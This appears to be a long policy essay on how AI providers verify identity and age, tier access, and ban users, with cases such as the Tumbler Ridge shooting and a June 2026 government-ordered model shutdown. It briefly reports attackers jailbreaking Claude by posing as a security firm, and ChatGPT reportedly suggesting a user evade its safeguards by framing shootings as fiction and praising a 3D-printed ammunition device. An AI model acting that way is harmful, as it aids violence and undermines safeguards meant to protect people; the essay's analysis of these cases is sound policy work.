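In October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they verified their identity with a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who lost a paid account two days after Anthropic charged him for it. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. One of them published a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, saying that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and staff had confirmed the findings. The letter didn't specify the violations. Another user appealed without success.

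Anthropic has not commented on the complaints, and the cause is unknown. Its rules don't mention citizenship. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that the rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country such as Russia or China. They also exclude companies registered there, those companies' employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by people or organizations from there. A passport doesn't show where its holder lives or works. Anthropic may have had other evidence, such as signs that an account was created in Russia, or an automated system may have treated the passport as evidence of location.

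Some details fit the second explanation. According to Meduza, the bans affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit from another country. But some users with Chinese passports passed the check, so a passport from an unsupported country doesn't always lead to a ban. People who passed with a Russian passport would also have had little reason to post about it. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans, or that the letter is authentic.

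Whatever the cause, these users lost all access to Claude, which is a severe consequence for a check with known error rates. An applicant who fails OpenAI's check for Daybreak, by comparison, can still use ChatGPT. Anthropic could reduce mistakes by telling people which rule it thinks they broke and accepting a visa or lease as proof of where they live.

Other people have no acceptable document. About 800 million people lack official proof of identity, many of them children whose births nobody registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. Few of them are likely to apply for advanced hacking tools, so requiring documents for a professional tier does little immediate harm. The harm would be much larger if providers required a passport for ordinary use. Daybreak also isn't available in every region, so some people with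 valid documents can't apply. For researchers whose countries don't issue a required certificate, Wybitul suggests temporary manual approval while providers work with local authorities on a lasting solution.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

Many decisions require only one fact about a person. For example, a provider needs to know where a user lives to apply its location rules, but it doesn't need the user's name.

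A digital credential can let users prove one fact about themselves without revealing others. A government puts facts such as name, date of birth and country of residence into the credential and signs them so that any alteration can be detected. The user's phone then sends the provider only the country, along with proof that the government signed it. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so the phone could prove that its owner is over 18 without disclosing a date of birth. An accreditation body could issue a similar credential to security testers.

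Complete anonymity would leave investigators unable to trace users and let a banned user return under a new account. A credential can partly solve this by generating a code that stays the same for one person at one company but differs at every other company. A company can ban the code without learning the person's name, and companies can't combine their records by comparing codes. If the issuer also kept a way to reveal the name under a court order, investigators could trace users, but users would have to trust the issuer and the courts.

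Someone can lend a phone with a credential on it as easily as a security key. Such credentials also wouldn't help most people without documents, since nearly 3 billion people still can't access digital ID systems. Anthropic doesn't accept mobile IDs, so Claude users can't yet prove their country of residence this way. These credentials would work best for simple rules about age or location. For access to penetration testing tools, a provider also wants references and past work, which are hard to check without knowing whose they are.

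## Age tiers for AI services

The main chatbot companies set different minimum ages for users. The table compares three of them with two companion services, Character.AI and Replika, whose users chat with invented personalities.

| Service | Minimum age | What minors get | What parents can do | What changes with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | A version with extra safeguards | Set quiet hours and study hours, receive some alerts | Safeguards end at 18 |
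| Gemini | Under 13 with a parent's approval | Extra filters for under-13s | Turn the app on or off | From 13 in most countries, children can manage their own account |
| Claude | 18 | No account | Not applicable | Adults can open an account |
| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in the EU | Guided stories, but no open-ended chat | Receive a weekly summary of activity | Open-ended chat from 18 |
| Replika | 18 | No account | Not applicable | Adults can open an account |

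In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting teenagers chat freely, after several families sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves.

Google lets people manage their own accounts from age 14 in Austria and South Korea, 15 in Vietnam and 16 in Bulgaria. Younger children need a parent to switch Gemini on, and Google emails the parent when the child first uses it. *Gemini Under 13*, a review by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that Gemini's extra filters stop some harmful content but still let through material that younger children aren't ready for.

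Anthropic restricts Claude accounts to adults, but, according to ConductAtlas' *Products Serving Minors*, it lets other companies build products for children on Claude if they block adult content and follow child safety laws. A 15-year-old who can't open an account may therefore still get answers from Claude through a tutoring app.

### What ChatGPT withholds from teenagers

Teenagers using ChatGPT get the same model as adults, with different settings. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the teen version may show less content involving graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, body shaming, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The model also shouldn't use romantic language with teenagers or suggest that it has feelings. Teenagers see no ads. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* adds limits in other products, such as hiding explicit links in the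 Atlas browser's search results.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT during certain hours or make new chats start in Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. They can't read the teenager's conversations. If OpenAI sends them a safety alert, it shares only the information they need to help the teenager, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) tested how well this works. Testers ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the August launch, more than 4,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, it failed to point teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where the institute thought it should have. Some protections were worse than before the launch. The comparison can't show that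 the teen version caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT in other ways during those weeks.

Parental alerts did badly too. In one test from *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), a tester posing as a 13-year-old used a new account to talk for 15 minutes about harming herself, and the linked parent received no alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Waiting for a pattern is a poor rule when someone describes a suicide plan in a first conversation, though it does prevent false alarms, which could needlessly expose a teenager's private worries to a parent.

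The study tools are easy to get around. A teenager can skip the tutoring by pressing "Show me the answer", or leave the study hours a parent has set by deleting a tag from the prompt. These workarounds matter less for safety than the missed alerts do, but they weaken OpenAI's claim that the teen version supports learning.

### Three ways to establish age

The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. Age assurance is meant to be more reliable and uses documents, faces or behavior.

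An identity document shows the user's exact age. The check fails when the user has no document, which is common among younger teenagers, or borrows one from an older sibling who looks similar enough for the user to pass the face check.

Face-based estimation needs only a selfie. Software trained on photos of people of known age estimates how old the user is without identifying them. Its errors are large compared with the age differences that matter here, because faces change little between 17 and 18.

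Behavior-based prediction requires no action from the user. OpenAI's system considers general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT, patterns of use and the age of the account. The system has little data on a new account, and it could mistake a teacher who spends every evening on algebra homework for a student. This method also requires analyzing every user's behavior, including adults'.

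ChatGPT combines all three. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can send Persona a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users can cover the document number, and the software stops predicting their age once they are verified. This check is much lighter than the one for advanced security tools because OpenAI does not need to trace a teenager's questions to a name.

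App stores can also supply users' ages. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that laws in some US states require app stores to verify ages and share them with developers. Claude's mobile app uses this information to turn away minors. The store still has to establish the age by one of the same methods, and the age it reports may be wrong if a family shares a device.

### How many 16-year-olds pass a face check

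NIST tested six face-based age estimators in 2024. On visa photos, the most accurate one was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best algorithm a decade earlier.

If the estimates follow a bell curve centered on the person's true age, an average error of 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years (3.1 × √(π/2)). Someone who has just turned 16 passes as an adult if the estimate is at least two years too high, which would happen about 30 percent of the time.

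Providers can reduce such errors with a buffer age. If the pass mark is 25, anyone who looks younger has to prove their age some other way, just as some shops ask customers who look under 25 for identification. The table gives the results for 1,000 people of each age.

| Group | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 21 | Pass mark 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-year-olds who pass as adults | 303 | 99 | 10 |
| 20-year-olds asked for more proof | 303 | 602 | 901 |
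| 30-year-olds asked for more proof | 1 | 10 | 99 |

Raising the pass mark from 18 to 25 stops nearly all 16-year-olds, but it also means asking most young adults for documents, including nine in ten 20-year-olds.

Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly. NIST's average error covers people of many ages, and an algorithm may consistently overestimate or underestimate teenagers' ages. NIST also found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. It keeps testing new algorithms, so the lowest average error may now be smaller. Even if it fell to 2 years, about 21 percent of 16-year-olds would pass an age threshold of 18.

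The right width for the buffer depends on what happens to adults who fail the age check. An adult placed in ChatGPT's teen version still has a capable chatbot, so a wide buffer does limited harm there. If a service has no version for minors, an adult who fails and has no document to prove their age cannot use it at all.

### OpenAI's error rate

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the start of behavior-based prediction on January 20. The company had earlier promised to default to the under-18 version when it wasn't confident about someone's age.

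The only known error rate for OpenAI's system comes from a leak. The Wall Street Journal found that the system at one point classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI was then preparing an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which it postponed indefinitely in early March. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

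About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so a 12 percent error rate would give up to 12 million of them the adult version. The actual number is probably lower, because teenagers who give their real age at registration get the safeguards whatever the software predicts. If half of the minors did so, it would be about 6 million.

Age detection also puts some adults in the teen tier. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with teen restrictions who saw the check needed to lift them as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens. With more than 1 billion weekly users, most of them adults, each percentage point of error would affect roughly 9 million people. Without the error rate for adults, the 12 percent miss rate for teenagers is hard to judge, since OpenAI could reduce it to almost nothing by treating nearly everyone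 as a teenager.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that age prediction can miss even plain evidence. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them for many days. OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The tests covered too few accounts to estimate an error rate, and the testers may not have behaved like real children. But OpenAI's rule is to move anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, which shouldn't require subtle prediction.

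According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since strengthened the system, which now keeps checking for new signals. OpenAI will also publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company hasn't committed to including error rates for age prediction. It would be useful to have the rates for both minors taken for adults and adults taken for minors, broken down by age, because mistaking a 13-year-old for an adult is worse than mistaking a 17-year-old for one.

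### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia has run the largest test of an online age limit. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and the limit applies even with a parent's consent.

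In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates, unused or held by someone older. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media. Children who lose an account can still use another they already have, open a new one with a false age, or watch videos without logging in.

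The better measure is the share of children under 16 who still use each service, taken from surveys with the same questions before and after the law. Even that wouldn't show whether they are happier or safer. The law's effect on wellbeing will be much harder to establish than its effect on accounts, because the law took effect across Australia at once and left no unaffected group there for comparison. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those who have just turned 16, but the older group is also affected when younger friends leave the platform.

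An AI age limit would also work differently from a social media age limit. Much of the appeal of social media is that friends use it, so removing some children makes the service less attractive to the rest. A chatbot remains just as useful to a child when their friends stop using it.

### The law on minors and chatbots

In the US, federal law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. States have gone further. California's chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires guardrails for teenagers on certain topics, referral to support services and public safety protocols. It also requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's changes covered the first two requirements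 but not the reminder. Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission has also opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from pornography and from content that encourages suicide. The regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with each other or search several websites, and chatbots that can generate pornography. A private conversation with a chatbot could fall outside those categories, and in February 2026 the government promised to close this gap.

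Under EU law, a company that relies on consent to process personal data needs a parent's agreement for children under 16, though each country may set a lower age, down to 13. That option probably explains much of the variation in Google's list. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

Australia's minimum age of 16 applies to social media, so it doesn't cover standalone chatbots. Since March 2026, separate industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual material and content that encourages self-harm, using age assurance where necessary.

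Most of these rules call for providers to limit particular harms rather than exclude everyone below a certain age. This approach fits the evidence reasonably well, since a classifier that recognizes a conversation about suicide can help a user of any age, including one who lied about their age. But it leaves companies to judge their own safeguards, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's results show that safeguards can work far less well than advertised.

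### Whom an age tier protects

Because most of ChatGPT's teen restrictions protect the teenager and not other people, they can work differently from a tier for hacking or virology.

Parents can reasonably decide how much risk their own child may take, so Google can let them decide whether a child under 13 uses Gemini. They can't accept a risk on behalf of strangers, and a parent's consent wouldn't justify giving a 15-year-old a software exploit. Protection from upsetting content can end at 18 because adults may choose risks for themselves, but a danger to others doesn't end at that age. When a teenager evades a protective tier, the harm falls mostly on that teenager, so a provider can tolerate more errors than it could with a tool for mass harm.

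On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a rule that combines the two purposes, protecting both teenagers and their possible victims. Constantin reports that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing in the conversation suggests violence. Protecting the teenager is the sounder reason, since the best evidence for raising the minimum age for buying guns concerns suicide among young people.

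The rule is weaker as protection for others because age is a crude filter, though it may still stop an impulsive teenager, who is less likely than a determined adult to look elsewhere. OpenAI will limit details of past mass attacks for everyone, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking." A universal limit is more consistent when the danger is to other people, though it hinders historians and journalists more.

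### One birthday or several steps

ChatGPT's teen protections end all at once. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic transition that is gradually reaching eligible accounts. The user gets about a week's notice before the protections switch off, the link to a parent ends and safety alerts to the parent stop. New adults can turn a filter for sensitive content back on, but it doesn't restore all the earlier protections. They can also invite a parent to link accounts again or name a trusted contact.

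Nobody becomes much better at handling a crisis within that week. Many people also leave home around 18, so the alerts may end just as the parent stops seeing the user every day. The possible rise in crashes among 18-year-old drivers is another reason to be wary of lifting every limit on one date, though the evidence for it is weak.

Mistakes make the sudden change riskier. If the software classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, the protections will end unless someone corrects the error. A linked parent gets a warning, but only the child can verify their age, and a teenager who wants the adult version has no reason to do so.

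A gradual scale might offer a strict version at 13, franker answers about health and relationships at 16, and adult access at 18 with some safeguards left on until the user turns them off. Alerts to parents could cover fewer things over the same years, because teenagers' interest in privacy is much stronger at 17 than at 13.

Age assurance isn't precise enough for such small steps. With the errors in the worked example, a pass mark of 16 would admit 50 percent of people who had just turned 16 and 40 percent of those who had just turned 15. Only identity documents could separate the two groups reliably, and requiring them from every teenager would create a large store of children's documents to enforce a fairly minor difference. Age checks already put such documents at risk, as the theft of ID photos from Discord's contractor showed.

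But a gradual scale doesn't have to be hard to cheat to be useful. If a family gave the right birthday, the provider already knows when the child turns 16 and could time the steps by that date without any new check. A 14-year-old who claims to be 16 could just as easily claim to be 18, so the middle step adds little risk. OpenAI could also make the change at 18 more gradual, without more accurate age data, by keeping the safeguards on and letting new adults switch them off one at a time. On a related point, Tech Policy Press questions whether safety and privacy always have to come at each other's expense.

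Graduated driver licensing also gives beginners practice. Teenagers on ChatGPT don't earn a higher tier by using the current one well, but they get years of experience before the limits end. OpenAI reports that 18 million people a week use its interactive math and science features. That figure includes adults and only measures use, so it is better evidence of demand than of benefit.

Fowler and the Youth AI Safety Institute want OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT until the protections work. That would be hard. The institute's own survey found that 67 percent of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot. Some would move to another service or claim to be adults, and would then have no teen protections.

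Whether a ban would still reduce harm depends on how much safer the teen version is than the adult one. Suppose 100 teenagers use the teen version, and after a ban 60 give up chatbots and 40 claim to be adults. Total harm falls if the adult version is less than 2.5 times as dangerous to each of them as the teen version (100 ÷ 40). The case for a ban therefore weakens as the teen version gets safer, because teenagers who lie about their age lose more protection. The calculation leaves out what the other 60 lose, including help with schoolwork that some of them can't get at home.

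On present evidence, fixing the teen version looks better than a ban, provided OpenAI does it soon. The company can measure and correct missed crisis referrals and silent alerts, whereas a ban would depend on the same age prediction that left a self-declared 13-year-old in the adult version.

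## Withdrawing access after misuse

No matter how carefully a provider checks age, identity and credentials, it will admit some people who later misuse its models. Closing a hosted account is technically easy and takes effect at once. Noticing the misuse, judging it correctly and keeping the person from coming back are harder.

### From a flagged message to a closed account

Suppose someone spends several evenings asking ChatGPT how to attack a local festival. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI would handle the case, including the automated systems that analyze what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

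When an account is flagged, a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer investigation or find that the user broke the rules. If the offense deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

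Human review protects novelists, journalists and people who are only venting, but it takes time. During a fast-moving hacking campaign, it makes more sense to suspend the account first and review it afterwards.

Detection also depends on which traffic the software checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. A contractor who asked for help with a pathogen there would not have triggered the classifiers.

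### Why access programs keep records

A reviewer can't look for a pattern of misuse if the provider deletes every conversation as soon as it ends. Anthropic therefore requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program. Organizations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models are exempt for their internal work. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores none of a customer's prompts or answers.

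Records matter more in these programs than on ordinary accounts because the classifiers block less. If a vetted tester is allowed to ask for an exploit, the provider has to judge from the surrounding work whether the target is the tester's own server or a stranger's. Records also reveal new jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that keeping customers' data for 30 days has real drawbacks, but says the company needs the data to study and counter jailbreaks. Records can also help honest users, since a tester accused of an attack can point to the conversation in which they described the client's permission.

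The main danger of keeping conversation records is theft. A security team's conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which makes them valuable to an attacker. Deleting records sooner reduces that risk but hides slow misuse. If a provider keeps records for 30 days, someone who makes suspicious requests six weeks apart will never have two of them on file at once.

### The range of sanctions

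Providers can respond to misuse in several ways short of a ban.

| Response | What the user loses | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | One answer | A single doubtful question | The user can reword it |
| Warning | Nothing yet | A first or minor violation | It alerts a real attacker |
| Lower tier | Reduced safeguards or a special model | Work outside the approved scope | Ordinary access continues |
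| Suspension | All access for a time | Unusual activity that needs investigation | It interrupts honest work |
| Ban | All access | Serious or repeated misuse | The person may open another account |
| Report to police | Privacy, and possibly liberty | Imminent danger to other people | A mistake can do lasting harm |

Penalties milder than a ban let a provider act on weaker evidence. If it could only ban people, it would have to choose between punishing them on weak evidence and waiting for more harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and past violations among the factors that determine the company's response. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to developers depend on how much violating behavior comes from their whole account. Anthropic can also pause an organization for unusual activity, which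 locks out members whose own accounts are in good standing.

For its security program, Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It may remove participants who serve customers without separate approval. OpenAI's guide to Daybreak has no clause on withdrawing approval, so the company's general rules presumably apply. ConductAtlas points out that those rules let OpenAI end access on a "reasonable belief" that someone broke them, but don't define the phrase.

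Such a low standard is easier to defend for withdrawing a higher tier than for banning an account. A tester who loses Red Team Access can still use ordinary Claude, while a banned user also loses tools they may need for unrelated work.

### Bans, appeals and mistakes

Anthropic publishes its ban figures every six months. The table combines the reports from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

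| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so most could have been for fake accounts, use from unsupported countries or breaking the rules on use. The higher success rate of appeals may mean that Anthropic's systems made more mistakes, that reviewers became more lenient, or that more bans were based on claims users could easily disprove.

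Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in those six months, but only about 3.5 percent of banned accounts appealed. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong in total. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since people who did nothing wrong have the most reason to appeal and nobody is likely to appeal for a batch of fake accounts. Still, some honest users must have given up without appealing. OpenAI's enforcement page gives no totals for bans or appeals.

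The companies' threat reports contain more information about serious misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 over cyber threats. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, and 54 had used it to move through networks they had already broken into. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. The figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, so the rise could partly reflect better detection of serious attackers.

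In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organizations that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It reported that the group had broken into a few of its targets.

### Detection time and re-entry

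The harm an offender does depends on how long each account lasts and whether the person comes back. A simple model combines the two:

harmful acts per offender = rate × time to detection ÷ (1 − chance of re-entry)

Someone who commits 2 harmful acts a day and is detected and banned after 5 days commits 10 acts. If the chance of returning with a new account after each ban is 0.5, offenders use two accounts on average (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) and commit an average of 20 acts. Either halving the detection time or preventing re-entry cuts this to 10, and doing both cuts it to 5.

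| Chance of re-entry | Acts if detection takes 5 days | Acts if detection takes 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 |

Halving the detection time halves the harm in every row. An obstacle to re-entry prevents more harm where returning was easier to begin with. Reducing the chance of return from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents 50 acts per offender, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents only about 3. A service that lets people sign up again with a new email address could therefore gain a lot from a fairly weak check.

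In the model, people behave the same way after they return, but in practice many will have learned how they were detected. If every later account lasts 10 days instead of 5, the average offender commits 30 acts, not 20. The model also leaves out offenders the provider never detects, and honest users it would ban by mistake if its detector were more sensitive.

The model has two more serious gaps. It doesn't account for people who got the instructions they wanted before the ban and still have them afterward. It also counts every act equally, so it is a reasonable guide to phishing or fraud but not to a single catastrophic attack.

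### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

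OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not report her, because it found no "credible and imminent planning."

The people suing OpenAI claim instead that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's own lawsuit alleges that company leaders rejected the review team's advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested either claim.

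Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't include the date the account was opened, so it could have gone unnoticed for up to eight months. Her name led OpenAI to the account, which suggests that a verified name on both accounts would have exposed her return sooner. But OpenAI would have had to check the identity of ordinary ChatGPT users, which would have reduced their privacy and made ChatGPT harder to access.

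According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT suggested getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered her chat logs released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. According to the ruling, she had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

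OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible in the months before O'Leary wrote. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March the minister asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

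British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. It might have, since police can visit a person and ask about weapons, while a ban only removes access to the chatbot. But nobody knows what police would have found eight months before the attack, or whether they would have had grounds to act. OpenAI did, however, lose track of someone it had just judged too dangerous to keep as a user. When reviewers ban an account over violence, the company should separately record its reasons for telling or not telling the police, especially if a manager overrules the reviewers.

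Reporting more people also has drawbacks. Police may turn up at the homes of people who wrote dark fiction or confided a passing thought, and others may stop asking for help. Between July and September 2026, according to Rijo, OpenAI referred cases to law enforcement over 200 times, but that count doesn't show how many of the referrals were justified.

The courts may decide how far the company's duty goes. By mid-November OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. The defendants asked a federal judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT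 is a licensed psychotherapist, as McIntyre reports.

The comparison with therapists is imperfect, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients well and OpenAI has more than a billion users. But in this case OpenAI's staff had read the conversations. A duty limited to accounts that human reviewers have already examined would be much narrower than a duty to watch everyone, though it could tempt companies to review fewer accounts. The evidence is still incomplete. OpenAI opposes the release of the chat logs, and The Canadian Press reported in October that the company is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

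### The shutdown of June 12, 2026

Governments can also make a provider withdraw access from people who have done nothing wrong. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to keep both models from all foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

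The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't tell foreign citizens from Americans in real time. An account might show a payment card and an approximate location, but those can look the same for a French citizen in Chicago as for an American. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone and left its other models available.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the concern was about a jailbreak, for which it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

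Access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that a Commerce Department letter of June 26 allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, these partners were a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and both models were available again the next day, although some of Mythos 5's international partners still had to wait. Ordinary users had been without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

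It isn't clear that Anthropic could respond more precisely if it happened again. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody outside the company knew what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

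Collecting every user's nationality in advance would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it would have required passports or similar documents from a very large number of people to prepare for a rare event. Even an excellent check that wrongly rejects 4 percent of genuine users would lock out 4 million of every 100 million. Collecting nationality does not seem worthwhile for most users, but it is more reasonable for the small groups with access to Mythos, whom Anthropic already vets.

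The government could have done less damage by requiring Anthropic to block only the disputed use for everyone until it had a fix, leaving Fable 5 available for other work. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports with them before publication, and monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Earlier warnings may make another sudden shutdown less likely, but they don't limit what the government can order.

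### Notice, reasons and appeals

Anthropic complained that the government issued the June order without giving specific reasons. Many banned users could make the same complaint about AI companies. On its enforcement page, OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users with details and reasons. In the OpenAI forum thread *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a developer describes a notice that had no appeal link and just told users to contact the help center. This is one person's account and may leave things out. The Russian passport holders who lost access to Claude in October also had trouble finding out which rule they had supposedly broken.

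Providers have a good reason not to disclose exactly which signal they used to detect an attacker, because the attacker could avoid it next time. But they can name the rule and the date of the violation without revealing their detection method.

Users banned by Anthropic can still log in to appeal, delete their account and, with some restrictions, export their data. Members of a paused organization can ask for a review. However, Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual and gives no deadline. An appeal that succeeds after two months may come too late for a developer whose product runs on Claude.

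Europeans may have stronger rights. ConductAtlas notes that the EU's Digital Services Act may entitle users to be told of a restriction, to complain to the company and to take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. Independent review is the most valuable of these, because a company has little incentive to look for its own mistakes and loses almost nothing when it bans one honest customer.

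A provider can suspend a suspicious account within minutes and still treat the user fairly, as long as it then tells the user which rule the suspension is based on, lets them reply, and has someone who wasn't involved review the decision within a few days. If the evidence is still weak after that, the provider can restore ordinary access and withhold only the higher tier.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and restore a dangerous person's access. In one harassment case, OpenAI's safety system flagged and banned a user, but the company reversed the ban and then failed to act on a detailed report of abuse. A good appeals process therefore gives reviewers the original records as well as the user's explanation.

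### Sharing ban lists between companies

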